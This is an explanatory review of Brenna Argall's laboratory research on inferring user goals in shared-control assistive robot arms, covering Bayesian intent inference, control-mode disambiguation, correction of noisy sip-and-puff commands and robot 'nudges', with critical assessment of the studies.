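# Brenna Argall on inferring user intent in shared-control assistive robotics

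## Why an assistive robot has to guess its user's goal

Assistive robots give physical help to people with disabilities. They include wheelchairs that steer around obstacles, powered prosthetic limbs, and robot arms that mount on a wheelchair and fetch, pour or feed. Commercial arms normally do only what the user commands, motion by motion. In shared control, also known as shared autonomy, the user's commands and the robot's together determine how the robot moves, so the robot can supply some of the precision that the user's commands lack. To help with the right movement, the robot needs to estimate what the user is trying to do, which roboticists call intent inference. Here, "intent" means the one goal the user has in mind from a known list, usually an object to reach.

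Brenna Argall's laboratory at Northwestern University and the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, adds partial autonomy of this kind to wheelchairs and robot arms. It has worked with Siddhartha Srinivasa's group on how people steer such arms, and with Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi on an interface that turns a paralysed person's remaining upper-body movement into commands. The work addresses what Argall (2015), in *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*, describes as a paradox: the more severe a person's motor impairment, the harder that person often finds it to operate the machine. Full autonomy would avoid this problem, but Argall notes that users of assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as they can.

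### Control modes and what they cost

A robot hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, and its gripper can open and close, which makes seven independent motions. The control interface, the device the user commands the robot with, rarely covers more than half of these at once. A joystick that tilts and twists covers three, and an ordinary two-axis joystick covers two. Many people with severe paralysis can use neither and rely on a head array (switches in a headrest) or a sip-and-puff (a straw that senses breath), which typically control one direction of motion at a time.

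Designers usually divide the robot's motions into control modes, each a subset that the interface can command at one time, and let the user switch between them. An interface with fewer dimensions needs more modes. A three-axis joystick needs three to move the hand and work the gripper, while a sip-and-puff needs six for the hand alone. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, used five modes for a two-axis joystick and seven for a head array. The switch behind the head stepped through the seven modes in a cycle, so a user who went one mode too far would have to go all the way round again. The left and right switches moved the arm one way or the other along the selected direction.

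Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time people spend switching modes. Six able-bodied people used a three-axis joystick to make a robot arm dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. The joystick stood still before and after each change of mode, and these pauses took up 17.4 ± 0.8% of the total time. (A summary of the joint project with Argall's laboratory, *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber-physical Systems*, gives about 15%.) Nobody became significantly faster at switching over about half an hour and an average of more than 100 switches.

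The participants had full use of their hands and used an interface with only three modes. The share is probably larger for someone using a sip-and-puff, though the study did not measure it. Herlant and colleagues also interviewed three people who use a wheelchair-mounted arm at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. They had trouble remembering which mode the arm was in, and they often gave up on tasks such as eating and left them to a caregiver. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, another experienced owner said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

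In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) had 8 people with spinal cord injury and 12 without do household tasks using a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff. Both groups found tasks with more mode switches harder, but the correlation was weaker among the injured participants (0.26) than among the others (0.49). So switching is part of the burden, but far from all of it. To reduce it, Herlant and colleagues had the robot switch modes automatically, and Tao (2025), in *LAMS*, uses a language model to do this.

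### Why the laboratory uses only the commands

The simplest way to find out what someone wants is to ask, and the next simplest may be to watch their eyes. Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021), in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, call eye movements the earliest and most reliable behavioural cue to intention, and their models were good at predicting what people steering a simulated robot were about to do. Argall's laboratory deliberately leaves out gaze information. Its robot arm has a depth camera, but uses it only to find the objects on the table.

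Gopinath and Argall give cost and adoption as the reasons. They want the assistance to be as invisible as possible and the system to stay close to the manual one people already operate. Argall (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Communication Constraints with Assistive Robots*, adds that wheelchair interfaces are already widely available and don't distract from the task, and that their users know them and can physically operate them. She planned to find out how much information the signals from these interfaces can yield, and to consider extra interfaces only if that was too little.

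Inferring the goal from the user's commands, without an eye tracker, is a reasonable choice because people abandon assistive devices that are a nuisance to use. But neither paper compares inference from commands with inference from gaze, so it is unknown how much leaving out the eye tracker slows the robot's guesses or makes them less accurate.

### A belief over goals

With only commands to go on, the robot keeps a belief over goals: a probability for each candidate, with all of them summing to one. Every command changes the belief by Bayes' rule. For each goal, the robot multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the command, which is how probable that command would be if this were the user's goal. It then divides by the total so that the numbers sum to one again:

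new belief(g) = P(command | g) × old belief(g) ÷ Σ [P(command | g′) × old belief(g′)]

where the sum runs over all candidate goals g′. Suppose a cup, a bowl and a spoon stand on the table and the robot has no reason to favour any of them. The user pushes the joystick in a direction that would be quite likely for someone after the cup, less so for the bowl, and unlikely for the spoon. Then the user does the same again.

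| | Cup | Bowl | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the command | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Belief after one command | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Belief after two commands | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The second update multiplies 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 by the same likelihoods, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each product by their sum, 0.46. A command with the same likelihood under all three goals would not have changed the belief.

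People change their minds, and a robot that is nearly certain of the old goal is slow to recognize the new one. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, therefore include a probability that the goal changes between one time step and the next, which they set at 0.1. Before each update, a little of every goal's probability moves to the others. In the example, this would lower the cup's probability after the second command from 0.78 to 0.76 and raise the spoon's from 0.02 to 0.03. The robot loses little confidence in the most likely goal and can recover more quickly if that goal is wrong.

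To calculate the likelihoods, the method makes its strongest assumption, that the user acts roughly efficiently. For each goal, Jain and Argall compute the command that the robot's own controller would issue to get there. The closer the user's command is in direction to the controller's, the more likely they take the user's command to be under that goal. A parameter β, the rationality index, sets how sharply the likelihood falls as the two commands diverge. At β = 0, every command is equally likely whatever the goal, so commands carry no information about the goal. A large β describes a user who hardly ever strays from the best route. In this version, they also use the distance from the robot's hand to each object, assuming that a nearer object is more likely to be the goal.

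The assumption holds less well with limited interfaces, even when the user makes no mistakes. If the cup is ahead, to the left and below, the efficient motion is a diagonal, but a person using a sip-and-puff interface can't command one. They have to move along one axis, switch, and move along the next, so each command is well off the ideal direction.

The other assumption is that the list of possible goals is known. Since the probabilities always sum to one, the belief will still settle on a listed goal when the user wants something that isn't on the list.

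### How well the inference works

*Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) gives the full account of the study in which Jain and Argall tested the method. They first checked how hard the problem is for people. Twelve uninjured observers watched a robot arm replay 30 recorded motions and named the object they thought it was heading for. An expert had steered the motions by joystick in scenes with two to four objects. The observers were right more often than wrong, but they were unsure a good deal of the time.

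The main experiment had 24 uninjured participants and 6 people with motor impairments (four with spinal cord injury, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy). Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and the other half used a sip-and-puff device. They steered the robot to reach for objects, pour, and put things in a dish rack, and in some trials they changed goals midway. As they steered, the computer ran several methods of inferring their goal in parallel.

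The crudest of these was a confidence function, a formula that scores how well the current position or command fits a candidate goal. This one used only the current distance to the object, with no memory of earlier positions: max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance and D was set to one metre. Jain and Argall's Bayesian method identified the right goal with confidence for significantly more of the time than the confidence function did, in both groups and on both interfaces. However, the scoring put the confidence function at a disadvantage. A prediction counted as confident only if the leading goal was more than 30 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and with D at one metre, the raw scores of two objects 20 centimetres apart can differ by at most 0.2.

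An older method, which infers the goal from how direct a route the user's whole path so far makes to each object, did best of all when users stuck to one goal. When they changed goals, it failed to recover, and the Bayesian method with the command model did better. Which method is better therefore depends on how often real users change their minds in the middle of a reach. The experiment did not measure that, because participants changed goals on instruction.

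Fitting β separately to each person also paid off: predictions were significantly worse when the researchers swapped in values fitted to other participants.

Assistance based on the inferred goal cut task time and the number of mode switches on both interfaces (p < 0.001). Some of that gain may come from practice, because every participant did the unassisted trials first.

Among the people with impairments, intent was often harder to read from a joystick with three dimensions than from a sip-and-puff with one, the opposite of what Jain had assumed. Jain's explanation is that limited hand movement or tremor makes the joystick signal noisy, so it reveals less about intent despite its extra dimensions. That is plausible, but only three impaired people used each interface and nobody used both, so the difference could just as well come from the people in each group.

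### From belief to help

Once the robot has a belief, it has to decide how much to act on it. Argall's group mostly uses blending, a weighted sum of the two commands:

u = α · (robot command) + (1 − α) · (user command)

Here u is the motion the arm carries out, and the robot command would move the arm towards the goal that is currently most probable. The blending factor α is the weight of the robot's command, and it ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1.

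In Gopinath and Argall's version, α depends on the probability p of the leading goal through a curve with three parameters:

- α = 0 when p is at or below a lower threshold ρ₁
- α = ρ₃ · (p − ρ₁) / (ρ₂ − ρ₁) when p lies between ρ₁ and an upper threshold ρ₂
- α = ρ₃ when p is above ρ₂

The robot gives no help until the probability of a goal reaches a first threshold. Help then rises linearly until a second threshold, where α reaches its maximum of 0.7, which always leaves the user some control. The thresholds were 1.2/n and 1.4/n for n candidate goals, so with three objects, help starts at a probability of 0.40 and reaches its maximum at about 0.47. In the example with the cup, a single command is enough to raise α from zero to 0.7.

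Jain and Argall were more cautious. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 and the same ceiling on α. In the example, the gap is 0.3 after one command, and the robot still gives no help. After two commands the gap is about 0.59, and α is roughly 0.33 if it rises in a straight line between the thresholds. The robot's belief is the same under both methods, but its behavior would feel quite different to the user.

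No setting is obviously right. Jain and Argall point out that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help. At the ceiling, the robot's command has more than twice the weight of the user's, so a person whose arm is heading for the wrong object has to work against the stronger command. But with a high threshold, the user does most of the work by hand before any help arrives. Argall's group has also let users adjust this curve themselves.

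That wait tends to be longest for the people who most need the robot's help, because their commands give it the least information. Someone with a severe impairment is likely to use an interface that commands one direction at a time, and to pause when tired and at every change of mode. If the three objects stand at the same height and the current mode moves the hand only up and down, a command to go down fits all of them about equally well. The robot's belief stays spread across the three objects, α stays at zero, and the person who has to switch modes the most gets no help. Jain's joystick result suggests that the number of dimensions isn't the only factor, since intent is also hard to infer when a person can't work the device cleanly.

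## Choosing the control mode that reveals the goal

If three objects stand side by side, a single sideways command might show which one the user wants, which up-and-down commands could not do. Gopinath and Argall (2017) used this idea in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*. In their method, which they call intent disambiguation, the robot works out in which control mode the user's next command would reveal the most about the goal, then switches to that mode. Gopinath and Argall developed the method further in their 2020 paper and tested it with eight people. Gopinath (2022) describes the simulations behind it in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*.

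### Commands that are easy to read

Inverse legibility reverses the older idea of legibility. Anca Dragan and colleagues call a robot's motion legible if a person watching can tell early on what the robot is reaching for. The most legible motion is often not the most direct. In an example from Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, a robot reaching for the right-hand object swings further right than it needs to, which makes its goal clear sooner. In inverse legibility, a person's command is legible if the robot can infer the person's goal from it quickly and confidently.

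People can be trained to give legible commands. In *Legible User Input for Intent Prediction* (2013), Lee, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people steer a robot's arm towards one of two targets by moving their own bodies. After a training session in which a display showed how confident the robot's prediction was, their movements were significantly easier to predict. The gain was larger for the four people who steered an easier, virtual robot, which suggests that people have less attention to spare for being legible when the steering itself is hard. Such training is therefore a poor fit for someone working a robot arm with a head array. Gopinath and Argall instead change which motions the interface can command, without asking users to change how they steer.

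Suppose two goals, A and B, lie ahead of the robot's hand, one to the left and one to the right. Call the sideways direction x and the forward direction y. A push along y brings the hand closer to both goals, so a user who wants A is as likely to make it as a user who wants B. A push along x moves the hand toward one goal and away from the other, so the robot should prefer a control mode that lets the user move along x.

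### How the robot scores a mode

On a real table the best direction is rarely so obvious, so the robot calculates a score for each one. It simulates the user pushing at a constant speed in one direction and runs its inference rule forward, to see what its belief over goals would be a short time later and then a longer time later. It does the same for the opposite direction. From each simulated push it takes four numbers:

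- Γ, the highest probability of any goal after the short time
- Λ, the differences between the probabilities of every pair of goals, added up
- Ω, the gap between the two most probable goals
- Υ, which measures how differently the probabilities would go on changing. For each goal, the robot divides the change in probability between the two times by the distance moved, and then adds up the differences between every pair of these rates.

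The score for the push is

D = w · (Γ · Λ · Ω) + (1 − w) · Υ

where w balances the short-term part against the long-term part. Gopinath and Argall set it to 0.5. The robot adds the scores for the two opposite pushes, then adds up the totals for all the directions that a mode contains, and picks the mode with the highest sum.

Here is the short-term part for the two goals, if the robot starts with no preference and a short push along x would shift its belief to 0.8 and 0.2:

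| Simulated push | Belief in A and B | Γ | Λ | Ω | 0.5 · Γ · Λ · Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left along x | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Right along x | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Forward along y | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back along y | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So x gets 0.288 and y gets 0. Λ and Ω are always equal when there are only two goals, but they can differ when there are three or more.

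Gopinath and Argall describe the score as a heuristic, and it has some odd properties. Because Γ, Λ and Ω are multiplied together, a tie for first place makes the short-term part zero. A push that ruled out the spoon but left the cup and the bowl tied would score zero on that part, even though it narrowed the possible goals from three to two.

The short-term part also measures how lopsided the belief would be after the push, not how much the robot would learn. Suppose the robot already gives A a probability of 0.9, and a push along x is four times as likely from a user who wants the goal it points to as from a user who wants the other goal. By Bayes' rule, the short-term part comes to about 0.49 for x and 0.58 for y, so it favours y, even though a push along y carries no information about the goal. The score for x is lower because a push towards B would make the belief more even. The long-term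 part counteracts this, and a robot that is already 90% sure hardly needs to disambiguate, so the problem may rarely matter in practice. During development, Gopinath and Argall found that the method worked less well with only some of the four features. Their later version replaces all four with a single measure from information theory.

### The simulations

The robot needs an inference rule to simulate its future belief, so its choice of mode can only be as good as that rule. Gopinath compared two simple confidence functions. The proximity function is the formula Jain and Argall used as their crudest method, except that it falls to zero at 30 centimetres from the object instead of one metre. The direction function is the dot product of the user's command and the line from the hand to the goal, so it is large when the user pushes towards the goal and negative when they push away.

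For each function, Gopinath computed the best direction of motion at 2,000 points in a space of 1.2 by 0.6 by 0.7 metres in front of the arm. The goals differed mainly in their x and z positions, so x and z were the sensible directions.

| | x | y | z | No choice possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity function | 579 | 615 | 446 | 360 |
| Direction function | 1,711 | 93 | 196 | 0 |

With the proximity function, the algorithm picked y, the least helpful direction, more often than any other. At 360 points every goal scored zero, so the algorithm had nothing to compare. With the direction function, it picked x or z at 95% of the points, and y only when the hand was directly in front of a goal.

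The algorithm simulates pushes only along the axes, but a joystick user can push diagonally. Gopinath also tested whether this simplification matters. At 500 points, he moved the simulated robot with 100 random commands that the chosen mode allowed, and recomputed the best mode after each command. The best mode stayed the same 89.24% of the time with three goals, 87.09% with four and 86.11% with five, so the simplification usually doesn't change the choice of mode, though it does so slightly more often with more goals. Neither simulation included a user with a goal, so they show that the robot picks sensible directions but not that it infers the goal any sooner.

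The 2017 paper also reports promising preliminary results from a pilot study on a real robotic arm. This is probably the pilot that *Learning Control Sharing Strategies for Assistive Cyber-physical Systems* describes, in which four members of the laboratory used two interfaces and began each trial in either a random mode or the disambiguating one. They switched modes less and finished sooner when they began in the disambiguating mode. But their laboratory invented the method, which may have biased the results, and the larger study did not find that the method saved time.

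### What to believe when the user stops

For the 2020 study, Gopinath and Argall replaced the confidence functions with an inference rule drawn from dynamic field theory, which models how activity in groups of neurons builds up and fades. A command that fits a goal raises that goal's probability and lowers the others. This fit depends on the angle between the hand's motion and the straight line to the goal, how closely the user's rotation of the hand matches the one the robot would command, and how near the hand is to the goal. Meanwhile, all the probabilities drift back towards equality at a speed that depends on a time constant, τ.

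The drift is there because assistive users stop so often. An old command is weak evidence of what the user wants now, and Gopinath and Argall argue that a robot with no fresh evidence should return to treating all goals as equally likely. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most even distribution that fits the evidence. Ordinary Bayesian updating also discounts old commands during a pause if it allows for changes of goal, but it doesn't necessarily make all goals equally likely. If the robot assumes that people switch from the bowl to the cup more often than back, its belief will drift towards the cup while the user rests. If it assumes that every change is equally likely, its belief will drift to equality as well, and the new rule loses this advantage.

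Gopinath and Argall compared the rules in 500 simulated trials with three to five goals, in which the simulated user sometimes changed goals and sometimes gave no command. The new rule identified the right goal 87.46% of the time and the Bayesian rule 87.43%. A memory-based method, which infers the goal from the whole path so far, was right 59.15% of the time. The accuracy figures leave out the periods without a command, when the new rule should do better, so they show only that it is no worse than the Bayesian rule while the user is steering. Its expected advantage during pauses is supported only by argument.

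However, someone who stops for two seconds to change modes most likely still wants the same cup. If τ makes the belief fade too fast, the robot discards good evidence at every switch. This most affects people with the most limited interfaces, because they switch modes most often.

### The user study

The eight participants in the 2020 study controlled a Kinova MICO assistive robot arm with a two-axis joystick in some trials and a head array in others. In the simpler task, they reached for one of five objects. In the harder one, they emptied a cup into one of two containers and then put it down in one of two places. The robot blended its own commands with theirs throughout. In manual trials, the participants did all the mode switching. In disambiguation trials, they could also press a button that switched the robot to the mode with the highest score. Each person did three manual and five disambiguation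 trials for every combination of task and interface, for totals of 96 and 160.

With the head array, people pressed significantly fewer buttons in the disambiguation trials, counting both mode switches and requests. With the joystick, they made significantly fewer manual switches, but their requests offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly on either interface. People made most of their requests early in a trial, when the robot had the least information about their goal, though they kept making them for longer with the head array.

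Gopinath and Argall think the head array saving probably came from the robot giving more help in the disambiguating mode, but the evidence for that is thin. The blending factor α averaged 0.27 in disambiguation trials and 0.25 in manual ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Another possible explanation is that the request button jumps straight to another mode, while going back by one mode on the head array takes six presses. A button that jumped to the mode with the quickest route, or even to a random one, might have saved presses too, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't report how soon the robot identified the right goal, which is what the method is meant to improve.

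The blending factor, α, is a poor substitute for that measure because the thresholds were so low. With five objects, each starts at a probability of 0.20, and the robot's help reached its maximum at 0.28. At that point, the robot's estimate still implies a 72% chance that it is helping the user towards the wrong object, and any further gain in certainty leaves α unchanged.

Participants completed 148 of the 160 disambiguation trials (92.5%) and 94 of the 96 manual trials (97.9%). Thirteen of the 14 failures were in the pouring task. With so few failures, the gap may well be due to chance, but disambiguation should make the tasks easier, and its completion rate was lower.

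Some features of the study worked against the method. Participants had to make at least one request in every disambiguation trial, and each request counted as a button press. This could partly explain the disappointing joystick result. Computing the mode also took 2 to 2.5 seconds, in trials that typically lasted 10 to 40 seconds. Gopinath and Argall suggest computing the modes in advance and storing them in a table, which would remove most of the delay.

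A more worrying finding is that people often asked for a mode and then switched out of it before giving any commands, so the robot learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall suspect that the participants didn't understand how their commands would help the robot, and recommend better training and a more transparent system. The mode may also have been no use for what the person wanted to do next, since the score depends only on what the robot would learn, not on which motion the task needs.

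Even so, the participants overwhelmingly preferred having the request button. They rated the statement that the chosen modes made the task easier at 4.88 out of 7, a little above neutral. Their highest rating, 6.19, was for the statement that they and the robot worked together, but the robot blended its commands with theirs in both conditions, so this rating is weak evidence about the choice of mode. Only four of the eight found the disambiguation system user-friendly. A study with motor-impaired users was left as future work.

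### Other ways to choose a mode

Herlant and colleagues also had the robot choose the mode, but they did so to save time, and their method assumes that the robot knows the goal. They assigned a time to each key press and mode change, then used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, to map which mode, vertical or horizontal movement, was quicker at each point in a two-dimensional simulated world. People switching by hand were in the quicker mode between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the layout. Thirteen able-bodied participants preferred having the computer switch for them, though they finished no faster.

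The two aims can conflict. Suppose the hand has to go forward and then left, and the current mode moves it forward. The quickest plan is to go forward first and switch once. The disambiguating plan is to switch to the sideways mode immediately and switch back later, which takes an extra switch but may let the robot help for the rest of the way. The extra switch makes most sense at the start of a reach. Once the goal is clear, the robot doesn't need more information about it, and Herlant and colleagues' rule is better.

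Gopinath and Argall planned to automate their mode switching. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input into High-dimensional Control* (2025) warns that automatic changes may not match what the user intends, and that users still have to anticipate them. Many people in Herlant and colleagues' experiment were surprised the first time the mode changed automatically, but all except two soon strongly preferred it. They were moving a dot towards a goal that the computer knew, whereas a robot that switches modes to find out the goal will sometimes interrupt a user who was already doing the right thing.

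More recent work has tended to avoid inferring a goal. Tao describes Gopinath and Argall's approach as dependent on intent recognition, which remains an ill-defined and difficult problem. Tao's system gives a language model a description of where the arm and the relevant objects are, and the model predicts which motion each joystick direction should control. The system does this at the start of a task and whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, and it learns from the user's corrections. Ten young adults used it to pour water and to shelve a book. By their third attempt, they averaged 3.9 manual mode switches for pouring and 3.3 for shelving, 71% and 64% fewer than with ordinary fixed modes. The model, GPT-4o, often confused two kinds of wrist rotation, but it is well behind current models.

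Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Point and Go*, redesigned the modes themselves. In their main mode, the user points the gripper in a direction and then drives it that way, so one mode covers movements that used to need two. In a study with 11 non-disabled people, average completion time fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds and mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4. Wang and colleagues object that methods like Gopinath and Argall's need a list of possible goals, which is hard to obtain in practice.

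Both systems cut switching by more than the 2020 study could show for disambiguation, although the tasks and interfaces differ too much for a direct comparison. Neither identifies the object the user wants, so the robot still has to infer a goal before it can help with the motion itself. Other groups are working on the weak points of goal inference. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) adds gaze to the evidence from the arm's motion, and *GUIDER* (2026) uses data from a real robot to evaluate inference without a fixed list of goals.

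*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) offers an answer to the complaint about transparency too, building on Dragan's original idea. The robot moves clearly towards the object it infers the user wants, so that the user can see whether the inference is right and correct it early if it isn't. This might have helped the participants who couldn't see what the robot was inferring from their commands, but it wouldn't explain why the robot had just changed the mode.

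## Noisy interfaces and robots that nudge their users

The inference methods described so far allow for inefficient steering, but they assume that the device registers the command the user meant to give. With a sip-and-puff, that assumption is often wrong. The straw distinguishes a hard sip, a soft sip, a hard puff and a soft puff. Some of these move the robot and others change its mode, so a puff that is too soft can trigger the wrong action. According to Gopinath, the usual causes are difficulty regulating breath, fatigue, stress and saliva collecting in the straw.

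### What the user meant and what the device measured

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, separate three things that most systems treat as one:

- the task action, which is what the user wants the robot to do, such as change mode
- the intended physical action, such as a hard puff
- the measured physical action, such as a soft puff

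A user may misremember which breath changes the mode, or remember correctly but fail to produce it. Gopinath and colleagues learn a probability distribution for each kind of error, separately for each person. They tested for memory errors by showing participants a picture of a task action and asking which breath produces it, and for execution errors by showing the name of a breath on the screen and asking participants to perform it. Participants had five seconds each time.

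The robot then works backwards from the measured breath:

P(task action | measured) ∝ P(task action) × Σ [P(measured | intended) × P(intended | task action)]

The sum runs over the breaths the user might have intended. P(task action) is how likely the user is to want that action at this point in the task, before the robot takes the breath into account.

Suppose a user wants either to change the robot's mode, which takes a hard puff, or to move it forward, which takes a soft one. They remember the right puff 95% of the time. A hard puff comes out soft 20% of the time, and a soft puff comes out hard 10% of the time. The robot has reached a corner where a sensible user would change mode with a probability of 0.95, and the device measures a soft puff. By the formula, the probability that the user wanted to change mode is still 0.84. It would be only 0.21 if the robot had no information about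 what the user should do next and gave both actions even odds.

The robot intervenes if the most likely task action differs from the one that the measured breath would trigger and the robot's confidence is high enough. It calculates confidence from the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Gopinath and colleagues tested two kinds of intervention. Filtering blocks the command, while correction replaces it with the action the robot infers the user wanted. When confidence is too low, the command goes through unchanged.

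### Blocking and correcting commands

Ten people used a sip-and-puff interface to steer a simulated point robot, which could move in two directions and rotate, along a path shown on the screen. They had 50 seconds per trial and did 360 trials, a third with no help, a third with filtering and a third with correction.

Correction worked best. People finished significantly faster, reported a lower workload, and almost all of them completed every trial. Filtering was the slowest condition, slower even than no help. The three modes formed a ring, so two switches the wrong way had the same result as one switch the right way, and people without help could reach the mode they needed by mistake. With filtering, they could not switch modes until they produced the right breath. They still rated filtering as more efficient than no help.

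In successful trials, both kinds of help reduced mode switches to five, the minimum possible, while people without help made up to three times as many. This result was close to guaranteed because the robot blocked or replaced unnecessary switches before they were counted, so it doesn't show that people took fewer breaths.

A bigger limitation is that the robot was given the path, so only one action was right at any moment. In the example above, that information accounts for the difference between 0.84 and 0.21. In a kitchen, the robot would have to infer the goal from the same noisy breaths it was trying to correct. It could also mistake a user's change of mind for a slip. Gopinath suggests correction for a wheelchair user hurrying over a crossing before the light changes, but if that person decided to turn back, a robot confident that they wanted to cross might override them.

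Some participants discovered that the robot would correct their wrong commands, and began to rely on it. Gopinath worries that this would erode their ability to operate the robot in the long run, and proposes that the system monitor their commands and temporarily turn correction off if they exploit it. He likens filtering to a strict teacher and considers it better suited to training. The study didn't measure whether anyone's skill rose or fell. For someone whose breath control will not improve, relying on correction may be sensible. The more general problem is that a person who gives any command and waits for the robot to fix it gives the robot no information about what they want.

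### Scoring a state by what it would reveal

In the 2021 study, the robot used its model of a person's errors to correct their commands. In *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022) use the same model to decide where to put the robot before the next command. The robot can change its position, its control mode or both, which they call a nudge. The earlier disambiguation method changed only the mode.

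To choose a nudge, the robot scores each nearby state s, meaning a combination of position and mode. The score replaces the four features of the earlier method with mutual information, which is how much the next measured action φ would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the goal g, on average:

I(s) = Σ b(g) Σ P(φ | g, s) · log₂ [P(φ | g, s) / P(φ | s)]

The first sum runs over goals and the second over measured actions, and b(g) is the current belief in goal g. P(φ | s) is the probability of the action averaged over the goals. If an action is equally likely whatever the goal, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the action contributes nothing.

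Take two equally likely goals and a user who has two possible actions:

| What the user would do in this state | Actions the interface flips | Belief after the action | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both goals | Any share | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Something different for each goal | None | 1, 0 | 1 bit |
| Something different for each goal | 10% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Something different for each goal | 30% | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.12 bits |

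Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% removes more than three quarters of the information. The best state therefore depends on which errors a person makes. If someone often confuses hard and soft puffs but never a sip with a puff, the robot should look for a state where one goal calls for a sip and the other for a puff.

The method also counts mode switches as evidence, which the 2020 method did not. Gopinath illustrates this with three goals on a grid. In the horizontal mode, the most informative states are directly in line with the middle goal, where a push left indicates one goal, a push right another, and a switch to the vertical mode the third. Far outside the area of the goals, the user would move in the same direction for any of them, so the score is zero.

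The full score subtracts a penalty for distance:

D(s) = I(s) − λ Σ b(g) · distance from s to g

The penalty favours states closer to the likely goals, so the robot can still choose when every nearby state is equally informative. In the study, λ was 1.

Gopinath and colleagues checked the score in 100 simulations with 3 to 30 goals. They defined the best state as the one expected to produce the largest gap in probability between the two most likely goals after one action. The score identified that state every time. However, they calculated both measures from the same model of the user, who keeps the path short and switches modes as little as possible, apart from occasional random actions. The match shows that the measures agree for this simulated user, but it isn't evidence that real people behave this way.

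### Taking turns with the robot

In the user study, nine people used a sip-and-puff interface to steer a simulated point robot towards one of three or four goals. Each person alternated turns with the robot. Users could wait as long as they liked before starting a turn, but once they had started, a pause of about 1.5 to 2 seconds handed control to the robot. During the user's turn, the robot blended its commands with theirs. On its own turn, if its estimate of the goal was uncertain, it moved to the highest-scoring state in the surrounding three-by-three patch of grid cells. Otherwise, it moved towards the goal.

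The comparison trials worked the same way, except that the robot always used its turn to move towards the most likely goal, or towards the average position of the goals tied for most likely. There were 432 trials, half of each kind.

| | Disambiguation compared with control |
|---|---|
| Mode switches by the user | Fewer (p < 0.01) |
| Turns taken by the user | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Share of the trial spent operating the robot | Lower (p < 0.001) |
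| Completion time | Shorter (p < 0.05) |
| Successful trials | 93.05% against 90.2% |
| Workload score | 32.75 against 34.45 (not significant) |

This is better evidence for disambiguation than the 2020 study, which found no time savings. The robot also gave significantly stronger help towards the right goal, which fits the explanation that it had become more certain of the goal.

The drop in mode switches is harder to interpret because a nudge could include a change of mode, while the robot in the comparison trials apparently only moved. Some of the switches users avoided may be ones the robot made for them. The p-values may also be too small because the test assumes independent observations, even though each person contributed 48 trials. The robot was so simple that the study can't show whether the advantage would hold on a real arm.

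The participants thought the robot worked out their goal more easily in the disambiguation trials, but helped them move towards it more effectively in the comparison trials. Both impressions make sense, because a robot that moves sideways to learn the user's goal doesn't look helpful at the time, even if it saves the user work later.

### Does a nudge leave the choice intact?

Gopinath and colleagues take the term "nudge" from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use it for a change in how options are presented that predictably influences a person without removing options or making the alternatives more costly. The robot's nudges fit part of this description well. They are meant to change what the user's next command reveals about the goal, not the goal itself, so they are less intrusive than a nudge meant to change what someone buys or eats.

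But the user could not act during the robot's turn or interrupt it, and they could trigger it by stopping to think or catch their breath. A nudge can also add work to what the user was about to do. If they were moving horizontally and the robot changes to the vertical mode, they need an extra mode switch to continue. For someone using a sip-and-puff, the assistance is supposed to reduce mode switching.

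So the robot's nudges don't strictly meet the definition, although the moves were small and people switched modes less overall. Letting any breath stop the robot would remove the most obvious objection. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot also takes over when the user lets go of the joystick, but it resumes blending in the user's commands as soon as they push the joystick again. Gopinath and colleagues suggest letting users choose how far the robot may move on its turn, and Gopinath adds that it may help to tell people when the robot is nudging them.

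### Nudging for human-AI alignment

Gopinath's dissertation closes with the broader argument that a robot can only help as well as its model of the user allows. Learning an accurate model takes a lot of data, which is laborious to collect from people with severe impairments, while experts' hand-built models can differ greatly from how people behave. Gopinath proposes to narrow this gap by "nudging the humans to behave in accordance to the model output". Training that rewards cooperation would help people adapt to the robot.

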